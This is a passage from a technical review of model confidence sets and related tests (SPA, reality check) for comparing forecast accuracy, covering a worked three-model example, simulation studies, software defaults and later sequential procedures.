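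L̄ᵢ − L̄ = (L̄ᵢ − L̄ⱼ)/2.

The standard error is also half as large, and the halves cancel. This makes tᵢ equal to tᵢⱼ and tⱼ equal to −tᵢⱼ, and the larger of the two is |tᵢⱼ|, which is T_R. With m models,

L̄ᵢ − L̄ = ((m − 1)/m) × (L̄ᵢ − the average loss of the other models),

and the factor in front cancels in the same way. T_max therefore tests each model against the average of all its rivals. It compares B, at 1.20, with the average of A and C, which is 1.50. T_R compares B with A.

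T_R's sensitivity to single pairs can also be a weakness. *Online Conditional Vine Copulas* (2026), which compares nine ways of forecasting electricity demand, notes that T_R then covers 36 pairs and one unusually large difference can determine its value. Both statistics still left the same single model in the 90% set there under all four loss functions. The risk is probably greatest for near-copies such as A and B, because the standard error of their difference is tiny and a small mistake in estimating it greatly changes the t-statistic.

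The programming error in the 2011 article would have given yet another result. The program used T_min, the smallest tᵢ, which here is A's −1.84. Its p-value is 0.07, so the test rejects at the 10% level. The program then followed the elimination rule for T_max and dropped the worst-looking model, C, although the evidence against C alone was too weak for T_max to reject. B would go next, leaving only A. In their 2014 correction, Hansen and colleagues explained that T_min has no natural elimination rule and that the accidental combination is not coherent except in special cases, which can lead to poor coverage. A footnote in their 2011 article uses the analogy of a murder to make a related point, that it is easier to detect an inferior model than to identify it.

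### Each model as the benchmark

The SPA test needs a benchmark, but a researcher without one can make every model the benchmark in turn and keep those the test does not reject. Statisticians call this inverting a test. Confidence intervals work the same way, since a 90% interval contains the values a test at the 10% level would not reject.

When A is the benchmark, both rivals have higher average losses, so the SPA statistic is zero and A stays in the set. When B is the benchmark, A has a t-statistic of 4.00 and the p-value is below 0.001, so the test rejects B. When C is the benchmark, A and B both have lower average losses, with t-statistics of 1.54 and 1.23. The p-value is 0.066, so the test also rejects C, and the set contains only A.

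Because she has run three tests at the 10% level, she can apply a Bonferroni correction by running each at 3.3% or, equivalently, multiplying each p-value by three. C's p-value becomes 0.20, so the set contains A and C.

The reality check gives a different set because it does not studentise. With C as the benchmark, the result is the same as for the SPA test, because the two rivals' differentials have the same standard error. With B as the benchmark, the statistic comes from A's advantage of 0.20. But the bootstrap assumes that C ties with B, and C's differential has a standard error of 0.65, so C beats B by more than 0.20 by luck in 38% of samples. The p-value is therefore 0.38, and B stays in the set. Hansen's recentring would not change this, because C's t-statistic against B is −1.23, which is above the threshold of −1.85 for treating C as a poor rival with 250 dates.

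| Procedure | p-value of A | p-value of B | p-value of C | 90% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCS with T_R | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0.12 | A, C |
| MCS with T_max | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 | A, B, C |
| SPA test, each model as benchmark | 1.00 | below 0.001 | 0.066 | A |
| The same with a Bonferroni correction | 1.00 | below 0.001 | 0.20 | A, C |
| Reality check, each model as benchmark | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.066 | A, B |

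### Which choice changes what

All the disagreement in the table comes from C. Without it, every procedure would compare A with B alone, find a t-statistic of 4.00 and keep only A. With C included, the researcher's choices change the p-values of B and C as follows:

| Choice | Model | p-value before | p-value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studentise the reality check | B | 0.38 | below 0.001 |
| Compare with the group's average (T_max) instead of each rival (T_R) | B | 0.0001 | 0.18 |
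| Search over two rivals instead of testing A alone | C | 0.062 | 0.066 |
| Test A against C in both directions instead of one | C | 0.062 | 0.12 |
| Correct for three benchmarks | C | 0.066 | 0.20 |

Whether a procedure excludes B depends on whether C's noise can affect its comparison of A and B. In the reality check, the noise affects the comparison through the critical value. In T_max, it does so through the average loss across models, even though T_max is studentised. T_R and the SPA test divide the difference between A and B by its own standard error, so C has little influence on the comparison.

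Whether C is kept depends on how strict the test is. Comparing C with A gives a one-sided p-value of 0.062, so C is rejected at the 10% level, but doubling the p-value would reverse that decision. Testing C against both A and B barely changes the p-value, because their differentials against C are nearly identical.

The model confidence set uses a two-sided test of A against C because either model could have the lower expected loss. With two models, a two-sided test at 10% gives the same result as two one-sided tests at 5%, one with each model as the benchmark. Since 5% is the Bonferroni level for two benchmarks, switching from a one-sided to a two-sided test of a single pair is the same as correcting for multiple benchmarks.

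The null hypotheses also differ. With B as the benchmark, the SPA test checks whether any rival is better than B, and its result decides only whether B is rejected. The model confidence set procedure tests whether all the models in a group are equally good, and it can remove a model only if every test up to that point rejects. If the test has low power for the group as a whole, as T_max does here, a model that would fail on its own stays in the set. The three models are almost certainly not equal, because A and B differ by four standard errors, but T_max does not detect this, so B stays.

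### The case against repeated SPA tests

In the 2011 article, Hansen and colleagues argued against inverting SPA tests. They first noted that a single SPA test, whether or not it rejects, gives little guidance about which models are best. Inverting the test, by making each model the benchmark in turn, solves this problem but creates two others.

Testing each of m models as the benchmark takes m tests, so the researcher has to lower the level of each test to bound the risk of wrongly removing any best model. If each test has a level of α/m, the Bonferroni bound guarantees that the surviving benchmarks form a model confidence set with coverage of at least 1 − α. But with 20 models and α = 10%, each test has a level of only 0.5%, and Hansen and colleagues considered the loss of power substantial.

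The other problem is that the SPA test's null hypothesis consists of inequalities. Hansen and colleagues argued that not knowing how many rivals tie with the benchmark makes false rejections hard to control and further reduces power. The model confidence set avoids this difficulty by testing only equalities.

They also argued that a researcher who has a benchmark can use the model confidence set by checking whether it includes the benchmark. The example shows that this isn't a full substitute for the SPA test. If she had chosen C as the benchmark in advance, the SPA test would have rejected it at the 10% level, but both versions of the model confidence set keep it. If she had chosen B, the SPA test would have rejected it with a p-value below 0.001, but the T_max set would still have included it. She would lose power by guarding against the wrongful exclusion of any model when she only wanted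 to test one.

### Covering each best model or all of them

The argument about multiplicity depends on what the set is supposed to contain. Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, the work that found the gap in the 2011 proofs, distinguish three guarantees for a set at confidence level 1 − α:

- Under weak coverage, the set contains at least one best model with probability 1 − α.
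- Under pointwise coverage, each best model has a probability of at least 1 − α of being in the set.
- Under uniform coverage, the set contains all the best models at once with probability 1 − α. This is the guarantee that the 2011 article aims for.

Inverted tests have pointwise coverage without any correction for the number of benchmarks. If model i is one of the best, no rival has a lower expected loss, so the null hypothesis of the test with i as the benchmark is true. A valid test at level α rejects it with probability at most α, so model i stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α. The tests with other benchmarks don't affect whether model i stays. Each SPA test still has to account for the number of rivals.

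If only one model is best, the three guarantees are the same, and the uncorrected set has the full coverage of a model confidence set. *Sequential model confidence sets* also notes that a correction for multiple testing is necessary only if models tie for best.

Suppose the only two candidate models have the same expected loss. Each model is the benchmark in a one-sided test at the 10% level, which has a 10% chance of removing it. The two tests can't both reject, so the set contains both models 80% of the time. With three models that have the same expected loss and whose losses are independent and equally variable, each stays in the set 90% of the time, but all three stay in it only about 74% of the time.

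When no models tie for best, the model confidence set keeps the best model more often than its nominal level requires. For example, if one of two models is better by a negligible amount, a two-sided test at the 10% level wrongly removes it in about 5% of samples, so the actual coverage is about 95% rather than the nominal 90%.

Exact ties seem unlikely between models that forecast in different ways. They are plausible when one model adds a useless predictor to another and the researcher treats the parameters of both as known. Uniform coverage may also appeal to someone who wants to keep a model that is almost as good as the best, although the formal guarantee applies only to models that tie exactly for best.

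The loss of power from the Bonferroni correction is also smaller than the 2011 argument suggests. With three equally good models and independent losses, the SPA test at the Bonferroni level of 3.3% has a critical value of about 2.09, compared with 2.05 for T_R at 10%. The difference grows once the model confidence set has removed some models, because its critical value falls while the Bonferroni level stays the same. If only two of 20 models are left, T_R has a critical value of 1.645, but the Bonferroni version's is at least 2.58, even if the other 18 models are so poor that recentring removes their influence.

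But the researcher could use Holm's stepwise method instead of Bonferroni's. After rejecting 18 benchmarks, she would test the remaining two at 10%/2, or 5% each, and the critical value would again be 1.645. In the three-model example, Holm's method multiplies B's p-value by three and C's by two. C's adjusted p-value is 0.13, nearly the same as its MCS p-value of 0.12 with T_R, and the set again contains A and C.

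Kim and Ramdas give another argument for the simple correction. Because of the gap in the 2011 proofs, they consider running their sample-splitting test for each model at level α/m to be the first direct method with valid uniform coverage. They justify the correction with the same union bound that Hansen and colleagues had mentioned.

Hansen's threshold doesn't fully solve the problem of inequalities, because it misses many mildly poor rivals. But the equivalence test often can't remove those models either, so which approach loses more power depends on how the expected losses are spread.

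Kim and Ramdas's simulations show how much the spread can matter. They scored 100 models on 1,000 observations, with independent, normally distributed losses that had a standard deviation of 1, and recorded how often each method removed one particular inferior model at the 5% level. One method tests that model against each of its 99 rivals using one-sided t-tests with a Bonferroni correction. Another estimates the distribution of the largest difference with a bootstrap, using software that *csranks* (2024) describes. Both methods are designed for pointwise coverage. For the model confidence set, Kim and Ramdas used the default settings of an R package but cut the number of bootstrap samples to 100.

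| Expected losses | One-sided t-tests | Bootstrap of the largest difference | Model confidence set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model 0; the inferior model and the other 98 all 0.1 | 15.4% | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| Best model 0.1; inferior model 0.2; others spread up to 1.0 | 28.5% | 36.3% | 4.8% |
| Three best models 0; inferior model 0.05; other 96 at 10 | 4.0% | 7.3% | 35.2% |

In the design with 99 equally inferior models, the model confidence set can remove a given one only after rejecting equality for the whole group and then finding that this model looks worst. The inverted tests compare it directly with its best-looking rival. In the design with 96 far worse models, elimination helps greatly because the model confidence set drops them all and then compares only four models, while the other two methods still allow for luck among 99 rivals. The 35.2% may overstate this advantage, however. By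 the normal approximation, a test among the last four models at the 5% level should remove the inferior one only about 20% of the time, so the package's default level may have been above 5%.

### How different sets can all be valid

A 90% model confidence set is designed to include the best model with at least 90% probability, but it need not exclude the others. A procedure that always kept every model would have perfect coverage. Two valid procedures can therefore keep different inferior models.

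Suppose the true expected losses in the example are 1.00, 1.20 and 2.00, the same as the averages the researcher observed, and that she could draw new samples of 250 dates repeatedly. A is then the only best model. The normal approximation gives these probabilities of excluding the other two at the 10% level:

| Procedure | Excludes B | Excludes C |
|---|---|---|
| MCS with T_R | 98% | 46% |
| MCS with T_max | 38% | 38% |
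| SPA test, each model as benchmark | 99% | 59% |
| The same with a Bonferroni correction | 97% | 37% |
| Reality check, each model as benchmark | 1% | 59% |

All five procedures keep A in more than 99% of samples, so here they differ only in power. The reality check and the SPA test are equally good at excluding C. T_R and the SPA test almost always exclude B, but the reality check almost never does. T_max excludes B only in samples where it excludes C first.

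The uncorrected SPA test is the most powerful of the five, partly because it guarantees less when models tie. Among the procedures that aim to cover all tied models at once, T_R has the most power in this example. In the 2014 correction, Hansen and colleagues recommended it over T_max because it gives smaller sets. With different standard errors, another procedure could do better. For instance, if every difference had the same standard error, studentising would have no effect and the reality check would no longer protect B from rejection.

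The researcher has to choose a procedure before seeing the results. If she ran all five and reported the smallest set, she could guarantee only 50% coverage without further assumptions, because each procedure has up to a 10% chance of excluding the best model. Actual coverage would probably be much higher, since the procedures tend to fail on the same samples. Reporting only the models common to all five sets has the same problem. In the example, this would leave only A, which looks like a stronger conclusion than any cautious procedure supports.

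The procedures' validity also rests on approximations for long samples. In a simulation with 49 forecasters, exactly one of them best, *Sequential model confidence sets* found that the 2011 procedure's 90% confidence set contained the best forecaster only about 80% of the time. The simulation applied the procedure sequentially over 1,000 dates, a use its guarantee was not designed for.

### Ranking models by MCS p-value

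The MCS p-values that researchers often list for their models do not necessarily rank the models by accuracy. In the example, T_R gives A a p-value of 1.00, C 0.12 and B 0.0001. But C's average loss is 0.80 higher than B's, and no test in the example provides evidence that C is better than B. C has a higher p-value than B because its losses are so noisy that the evidence against it is weak.

A model's MCS p-value determines the lowest confidence level at which the set includes it. C's p-value of 0.12 means that the T_R set includes it at confidence levels above 88% and excludes it below that. B enters the set only at about 99.99%.

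The order of elimination can also depend on the statistic. T_max eliminates C first but gives B and C the same MCS p-value of 0.18, although their average losses are 1.20 and 2.00. Such ties are common because each MCS p-value is the running maximum of the p-values from the sequence of tests. Two models with MCS p-values of 0.30 and 0.90 are both in the 90% set, but the gap between those values doesn't show that one model is better than the other.

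A ranking with a statistical guarantee requires confidence sets for the ranks themselves. *csranks* describes how to build them, using the example of countries compared on some measure of performance. The researcher computes confidence intervals for the differences between one country and each of the others, wide enough that they all hold at once at the chosen confidence level, and then counts the countries that are clearly better and those that are clearly worse. If two of ten countries are clearly better and five are clearly worse, the confidence set for the country's rank runs from 3 to 5. A slightly stricter version covers the ranks of all the countries at once.

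At the 90% level, with the critical value of 1.96 for all pairs, this method finds only one clear difference among the three models, between A and B. A therefore ranks 1 or 2, B ranks 2 or 3, and C could rank 1, 2 or 3. Only A and C could rank first, which matches the T_R set, but the order of B and C remains open.

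## How much the statistic matters in practice: simulations, applications and software (2011 to 2026)

In the three-model example, one very noisy model caused all the disagreement between T_max and T_R, but the two statistics can also disagree when every model's losses are equally noisy.

T_max is slightly better than T_R at detecting one bad model among good ones, but much worse at detecting one good model among bad ones. Suppose ten models have independent, equally variable losses, and one is worse than the other nine by four standard errors of a model's average loss. By the normal approximation, the first equivalence test at the 5% level rejects 89% of the time with T_max and 81% of the time with T_R. If one model is instead better than the other nine by the same amount, T_R still rejects 81% of the time, but T_max rejects only 14% of the time, because each of the nine poor models is only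 0.4 standard errors above the group's average.

### Simulated forecasts of large losses

Lukas Bauer's *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* applies the model confidence set with both statistics to simulated forecasts of value at risk, the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small percentage of days, such as 1%. Bauer simulated returns whose volatility rises more after price falls than after price gains, and compared five forecasting models. One is the true model, and the other four assume normally distributed shocks, ignore the stronger reaction to falls, make both mistakes, or assume that volatility never changes. Bauer fixed all the parameters in advance, so there is no estimation error. The wrong models' expected losses are between 1% and 10% higher than the true model's, which is similar to the gaps in published comparisons.

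The main loss function is the tick loss. For a 1% forecast, it is the distance between forecast and return, multiplied by 0.99 on days when the portfolio loses more than the forecast and by 0.01 on all other days.

Bauer first compared the true model with the model that assumes normal shocks, using a two-sided Diebold–Mariano test at the 5% level. T_max and T_R are equal when there are only two models, so the results apply to both statistics.

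| Value at risk | Days | Test favours the true model | Test favours the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 251 | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| 1% | 2,500 | 8.6% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 251 | 26.9% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 2,500 | 72.7% | 0.0% |

With a year of 1% forecasts, a significant result favored the wrong model about 20 times as often as the right one because, as Coelho noted, only a handful of days can show that a model understates the risk.

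The pairwise tests had so little power that Bauer discussed the model confidence set mainly at the 75% confidence level. The table shows the T_max results for the five models in the simulated market with the fewest extreme returns.

| Days | 1% forecasts: set contains the true model | Average size of set | 10% forecasts: set contains the true model | Average size of set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 53.3% | 3.1 | 90.8% | 3.9 |
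| 251 | 81.2% | 3.8 | 95.2% | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 91.6% | 3.5 | 97.0% | 3.2 |
| 2,500 | 96.6% | 3.2 | 98.4% | 2.8 |

For 1% forecasts over 63 days, the coverage is far below the nominal 75%. The sets are smaller at 63 days than at 251 only because the procedure eliminates good models by mistake. In the market with the most extreme returns, it eliminated the true model in 49% of the 63-day samples and the model with normal shocks in 8%. Even with 1,000 days, it eliminated the true model more often than the model with normal shocks (9% against 5%). Bauer therefore advises against using the procedure over such short periods to choose models for averaging, as some researchers have done.

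With more data, coverage is well above 75%, as the theory predicts when only one model is best. Bauer concludes that researchers with four or more years of data can safely use a low confidence level. But with ten years of data, the set still contained about three of the five models.

Bauer also added five more models, some better and some worse than the original wrong ones. With 1,000 days of 10% forecasts in the same market as in the table, the set then contained the true model 98.7% of the time, up from 97.0%, but it kept 6.7 of ten models, compared with 3.2 of five before.

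Bauer repeated the five-model simulations with T_R but presented the results only as graphs in an appendix, without discussing where the two statistics differ. The study is therefore much better evidence on how many days of data a comparison of tail forecasts needs than on which statistic to use.

### Two applications that report more than one statistic

In the 2003 study of 55 volatility models, the two statistics gave fairly similar 90% sets for squared-error loss. The semi-quadratic statistic T_SQ kept 19 models, all of which were among the 23 that T_R kept. At the 75% level, T_R still kept 23 models, but T_SQ kept only eight.

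The T_R set contains the same 23 models at any confidence level between 56% and 92%, because the running maximum gave 15 of them the same MCS p-value, 0.444, and the next lower value was 0.078.

The same table has an example of how little the p-values reveal about accuracy. AGARCH(2,1) and GQARCH(2,1) are two ways of writing the same equation, and Hansen and colleagues report identical average losses for them under both loss functions. Their MCS p-values with T_R are 0.444 and 0.630 because the procedure happened to eliminate one before the other.

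*Online Conditional Vine Copulas* compared electricity demand forecasts and obtained the same 90% set with T_max and T_R. Under the variogram score, one of its four loss functions, the two statistics gave different p-values for two of the eight eliminated models. The T_R p-values were 0.068 and 0.057, so a 95% set based on T_R would have kept both models. The T_max p-values were also below 0.10. Under the other three loss functions, all eight eliminated models had T_R p-values of 0.000, and differences that clear are significant with either statistic.

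### The estimation window

Choices other than the statistic can also change a model confidence set. In their 2010 supplement, Hansen and colleagues repeated the inflation comparison with an expanding estimation window (Clark and McCracken's recursive scheme) instead of a rolling one. The table gives the number of forecasts, out of 19, in each 90% set, using 12-month bootstrap blocks. The rolling-window p-values match those in the 2011 article, so the supplement presumably contains the same programming error and uses T_min throughout.

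| Measure of inflation | Period | Rolling window | Expanding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price index | 1970–1983 | 9 | 3 |
| Consumer price index | 1984–1996 | 19 | 18 |
| Consumer spending deflator | 1970–1983 | 13 | 1 |
| Consumer spending deflator | 1984–1996 | 19 | 18 |

For the deflator in the earlier period, a rolling window leaves 13 forecasts that could be the best, and an expanding window leaves only one. Part of this difference arises because a regression estimated on all past data makes different forecasts from one estimated on recent data. The expanding window also has weaker theoretical support, because the loss differentials may not be stationary.

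The monthly no-change rule is a cleaner case because it has no parameters to estimate. Its forecasts of consumer prices for 1984 to 1996 are therefore the same under both estimation schemes. But its MCS p-value is 0.122 when the rival models use a rolling window and 0.003 when they use an expanding one, so the 90% set includes the rule in the first case but not in the second.

The 17 estimated models had an average squared error of about 2.12 with the rolling window and 1.93 with the expanding one. The best forecast, the yearly no-change rule, was therefore further ahead of the others with the rolling window, which should have made equality easier to reject. The p-value was higher instead, probably because the rolling-window losses were much noisier. Against the group that included the 20 pooled forecasts, the monthly rule's p-value was 0.000 with either window.

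### Block length

The supplement gives every p-value for blocks of 6, 9 and 12 months. Most conclusions were the same for all three, but models near the threshold moved in and out of the sets. Two forecasts of the spending deflator for 1984 to 1996, both estimated on rolling windows, moved in opposite directions:

| Forecast | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor summarising many interest rates | 0.029 | 0.085 | 0.161 |
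| Median of forecasts based on measures of money | 0.181 | 0.223 | 0.095 |

At the 90% level, the set includes the interest-rate forecast only with 12-month blocks and the money forecast only with shorter blocks. Changing the block length doesn't make the procedure stricter or more lenient for all models alike, because it affects the estimated noise of each comparison differently.

Block length also affected the size of some sets. With the expanding window, the 90% set for consumer prices in 1970 to 1983 contained five forecasts with blocks of 6 or 9 months and three with blocks of 12. The two that dropped out had p-values of 0.109, 0.107 and 0.100 with blocks of 6, 9 and 12 months, so the evidence against them barely changed.

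Hansen and colleagues note that the best block length is hard to estimate when there are many models, and suggest checking that the result holds across several lengths. This is useful advice, but it requires the researcher to report p-values as well as sets, because someone who saw only the two sets for 9 and 12 months would think that the money forecast had gone from good to bad.

### The loss function

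In the volatility study, the loss function mattered more than the statistic. Under absolute error, both statistics left only VGARCH(1,2) in the model confidence set, although it ranked sixth under squared error. EGARCH(2,2) had the third-lowest average squared error of the 55 models but only the 20th-lowest absolute error, and its T_R p-value fell from 0.934 under squared error to 0.054 under absolute error.

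Different loss functions can rank two forecasts differently even if they have the same form. The linex loss has a shape parameter a, which controls how unevenly it treats errors in the two directions:

L = exp(a × u) − a × u − 1,

where u is the outcome minus the forecast. Suppose that one forecast is always 1 too low and another is always 1.2 too high. With a = 0.25, their losses are 0.034 and 0.041, so the first is better. With a = 1, they are 0.72 and 0.50, and the second is better. The ranking reverses at a value of about 0.5. Someone for whom underforecasting is expensive should prefer the second forecast, and someone who minds both errors about equally should prefer the first.

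A researcher who knows how serious each error is can set the loss function's shape parameter accordingly, but often she does not know. Trying several values and reporting the one that gives a significant result is data snooping, just like searching through many models. Sander Barendse and Andrew Patton (2022), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter*, developed tests that cover a range of values at once. For two forecasts, the null hypothesis is that their expected losses are equal at every value in the range. The test combines the evidence from all the values and uses a critical value that allows for the search. A one-sided version tests whether one forecast is at least as good as the other throughout the range.

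A simpler method, one joint chi-squared test on a grid of values, becomes unreliable as the grid gets finer. The differentials at neighbouring values are almost identical, so their covariance matrix becomes nearly impossible to invert. Barendse and Patton found in simulations that existing methods became unreliable in this way as the number of values grew, while their own tests kept good error rates and power.

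Bauer's simulations show that a loss function's shape parameter can matter even when it doesn't affect the true ranking. The tick loss is the b = 1 case of a family of loss functions in which larger values of b give more weight to turbulent days. The true forecast has the lowest expected loss for every b. The table gives Diebold–Mariano test results for 1% forecasts over 2,500 days, again comparing the true model with the one that assumes normal shocks.

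| b | Test favours the true model | Test favours the wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.1% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 8.6% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 2.6% |

Bauer found no consistent differences between the loss functions overall, and the model confidence sets were similar. But in this comparison, a test with b = 2 would be more likely to reject in favour of the wrong model than the right one, even with ten years of data. This is probably because a few very turbulent days then dominate the average, which leaves even less usable information about the tail.

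### Software defaults

Many researchers probably never choose a statistic, because their software has a default. The R package MCS, whose version 0.2.1 dates from October 2026 (Catania, 2026, *MCS*), uses T_max unless the user asks for T_R. The Python package arch offers the same two statistics but uses T_R by default. The R package rugarch, which is for volatility models, reports results for both T_R and T_SQ (*Model Confidence Set Test*).

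| | MCS (R) | arch (Python) | rugarch (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | T_max, T_R | T_R, T_max | T_R, T_SQ |
| Default statistic | T_max | T_R | both |
| Default level α | 15% | none, the user must set it | none, the user must set it |
| Default number of bootstrap samples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Default block length | estimated, at least 3 | square root of the number of dates | 1 |
| Main results | average losses, p-value of each test, MCS p-values | MCS p-values, models in and out of the set | sets and p-values for each statistic |

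These defaults can lead to very different sets. In the three-model example, T_max gave a p-value of 0.18 for the whole group, so MCS at its default 15% level would keep A, B and C. With T_R, the p-values of B and C were 0.0001 and 0.12, so arch at the same 15% level would keep only A. (These are the normal-approximation p-values, and the packages' bootstraps would give slightly different ones.)

The block lengths differ almost as much. For 250 dates, arch uses blocks of about 16. MCS fits an autoregression to each series of loss differences and uses the largest number of significant coefficients as the block length, with a minimum of 3. If the differences have little autocorrelation, MCS therefore uses blocks of 3. The rugarch default of 1 draws single dates, which ignores autocorrelation. The 100 bootstrap samples in rugarch are also too few for borderline cases. If the exact p-value is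 0.10, the estimate from 100 samples has a standard error of 0.03, so it could easily be 0.05 or 0.15. The standard error is 0.009 with 1,000 samples and 0.004 with 5,000.

Readers can allow for such differences if researchers report their settings. *Realized Tail-Risk Conditional Autoregressive Expectile Models* (2026), which compares forecasts of extreme losses, does this well. It names the MCS package and states that it used T_R instead of the default statistic, with 5,000 bootstrap samples and the automatic block length, subject to a minimum of three.

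For the SPA test, arch returns Hansen's lower, consistent and upper p-values, and its documentation generally recommends the consistent one. In the example in arch's *Multiple Comparisons*, the three values are 0.468, 0.555 and 0.557 respectively. The small gap between the consistent and upper values suggests that the comparison had few clearly poor rivals.

### Errors in formulas and manuals

Some descriptions of the procedure do not match the 2011 article, and a few of the differences would change the results. The article that introduced the R package, *The Model Confidence Set package for R*, defines the T_max statistic correctly but leaves the square root out of the elimination rule, so the printed rule divides each model's excess loss by its variance instead of its standard error. Suppose one model's loss is 0.3 above the group's average with a standard error of 0.1, and another's is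 0.8 above it with a standard error of 0.2. Their t-statistics are 3 and 4, so the correct rule drops the second. The printed rule gives 0.3/0.01 = 30 and 0.8/0.04 = 20, so it drops the first. This is probably a misprint, but anyone who programmed the rule from the article could eliminate the wrong model. Bauer's formula for the Diebold–Mariano statistic also omits the square root, although later formulas in the paper include it.

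The sources also define a model's relative loss differently, but this does not change the t-statistic, because the standard error changes by the same factor. The R package article divides the sum of the model's loss differences from the other models by m − 1, the 2011 article divides by m, and the 2003 study uses both versions in different places.

The sample output in the R package article is more misleading. It comes from a comparison of 40 volatility models at the 20% level with T_max, which left 31 in the set. The output labels its values for both statistics as MCS p-values, and 18 of the 31 models have a T_max value of exactly 1.0000. Under the 2011 definition, the surviving models' p-values would come from continuing the elimination until one model was left, which would make this many values of exactly 1 very unlikely. The printed values fall steadily as a model's own t-statistic rises,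 so they seem to be the share of bootstrap maxima that exceed that t-statistic. The manual for the current version, Catania's *Package {MCS}*, lists the p-value of each test and the cumulative MCS p-values separately.

In the same output, two of the 31 surviving models have T_R values below 0.20. The software used T_max to decide which models to eliminate, so these two would not necessarily have failed a full T_R run.

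An earlier manual for the package, on R-universe, calls the setting alpha the confidence level of the tests, but it is the significance level. A user who therefore entered 0.90 would get a set with 10% confidence, which would usually contain very few models.

A model's MCS p-value is the largest test size at which the model is in the set, but the arch documentation describes it as the smallest. Someone who followed the documentation would keep the models with low p-values and discard the best ones.

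The manual for Aptech's statistical program GAUSS describes the model confidence set as the smallest set that contains the best model with the chosen probability, but the 2011 procedure does not look for the smallest set. The manual gives a formula only for T_max, which produced a larger set than T_R in the three-model example.

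## Later procedures that change the guarantee or the question (2011 to 2026)

The 2011 procedure has limits that correct software and a well-chosen statistic don't remove. When models tie for best, the risk of wrongly dropping one stays near α however long the sample. The guarantee holds only if the data are analysed once. The procedure averages losses over all conditions, and its theory fails when two models would make identical forecasts if their parameters were known. Later procedures address each of these limits, usually by giving up something else.

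### Making both errors vanish

Corradi and Distaso (2010), in *Multiple forecast model evaluation*, proposed a set for which the probabilities of dropping a best model and of keeping an inferior one both go to zero as the sample grows. The researcher compares the models in pairs and drops the worse model of a pair if the pair's t-statistic exceeds √(2 log log n), the threshold that Hansen used to find poor rivals. She repeats this until no remaining pair has a t-statistic above the threshold.

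The order of the comparisons does not matter. Suppose Y beats X and Z beats Y, both by more than the threshold. The standard error of the difference between X and Z is at most the sum of the other two standard errors, so Z also beats X by more than the threshold. X is therefore eliminated even if Y was eliminated first. In the three-model example with one noisy model, the threshold for 250 dates is 1.85, so the procedure removes B and keeps A and C, as with T_R.

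The procedure's weakness is its threshold, which grows extremely slowly with the number of dates and ignores the number of models. If two models tie, the procedure drops one of them 6.4% of the time with 250 dates and still 2.2% of the time with a million. If 20 models with independent, equally variable losses all tie, the chance of wrongly dropping at least one is 95% with 250 dates and 74% with a million, by the normal approximation. Corradi and Distaso gave no simulations, and these figures suggest that the long-sample guarantee is a poor guide to performance in samples of any realistic length.

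The same chapter places Hansen's test in a wider family of tests of a benchmark. One of these tests sums the squares of the positive t-statistics instead of taking the largest. If ten independent rivals each have a t-statistic of 1.3, the largest is far below its 5% critical value of 2.57, but the sum is 16.9, above its critical value of about 11.8. The sum is better at detecting many small advantages, although rejecting the benchmark this way doesn't show which rival to use.

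### How strong a signal the set needs

Diego Aparicio and Marcos López de Prado concluded in 2018 that the model confidence set needs a very high signal-to-noise ratio to be useful for choosing trading strategies. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose 100 strategies have independent, equally variable returns, and only one has any skill. Its Sharpe ratio is its average annual return above the risk-free rate divided by the annual standard deviation of its returns. With five years of data, the skilled strategy needs a Sharpe ratio of roughly 2.7 for an even chance of being the only one left in a 95% set based on T_R. If the researcher had picked that strategy in advance and tested it alone against zero, a ratio of 0.74 would have given an even chance of detecting its skill.

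Most of the gap comes from the ten or twenty luckiest unskilled strategies. They survive the early rounds, and separating them from the skilled one with T_R then requires a critical value that allows for every pair of surviving strategies. Strategies with highly correlated returns would be easier to tell apart.

### Sets that stay valid as data arrive

*Sequential model confidence sets* replaces the fixed-sample test with one that the researcher can check at every date. The probability that the set ever leaves out a best model is at most α.

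The method works like a series of bets against the claim that model i is at least as good as model j. The bettor starts with one unit of money and at each date multiplies what she has by 1 + λd, where d is model i's loss minus model j's and λ is the size of the bet. If the claim is true, she can't expect to gain, and by Ville's inequality the probability that her money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. At the 10% level she can therefore reject the claim as soon as she has ten units, whenever that happens. Her money is a running measure of the evidence against the claim, which statisticians call an e-process.

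Suppose d always lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the bet is λ = 0.5, and model i's loss is 0.2 higher than model j's at every date. A stake of one unit then grows by 10% per date and passes ten units after 25 dates. With 49 models, the researcher averages model i's 48 bets. If all but one end up worthless, the remaining bet has to reach 480 units to bring the average to ten, which takes 65 dates. Correcting for testing all 49 models raises the requirement further.

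The sequential set is safe but slow to shrink. In the simulation with 49 forecasters, it never dropped the best one in 1,000 runs, although the nominal risk was 10%. After 1,000 dates it still contained 8.4 forecasters on average. The 2011 procedure generally gave smaller sets there, but with the low coverage already described. The sequential guarantee does not rely on long samples or a bootstrap, but it requires the loss differentials to be bounded. Squared errors have no upper limit, so the researcher needs to assume something about the tails of the distribution instead.

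"Best" also needs a new definition, because the models' relative accuracy may change. Under the strictest definition, a best model has the lowest expected loss at every date, given what was known just before. One simulated forecaster was ideal on six days of the week but slightly worse than some rivals on Sundays, so no model was best in this sense. A looser definition requires the lowest average expected loss up to every date, and this forecaster meets it. The loosest requires the lowest average only up to the current date, so a model can leave the set and come back.

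One study compared nine methods for forecasting wind gusts at 166 German weather stations from 2016 to 2023, while the weather service changed its underlying model three times. When losses were averaged over all the stations, two neural-network methods stayed in the set throughout and the others dropped out one by one. At 55 individual stations, however, methods that had left the set came back towards the end. A single test at the end of the period might have missed that these methods had been uncompetitive for years.

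A second application used the strictest definition to compare six forecasts of weekly Covid-19 deaths in the United States. Two forecasts that combined other models stayed in the set throughout, at every quantile examined. One epidemiological model left the set earlier than a naive rule that repeated the latest figure.

### Confidence sets for the index of the best model

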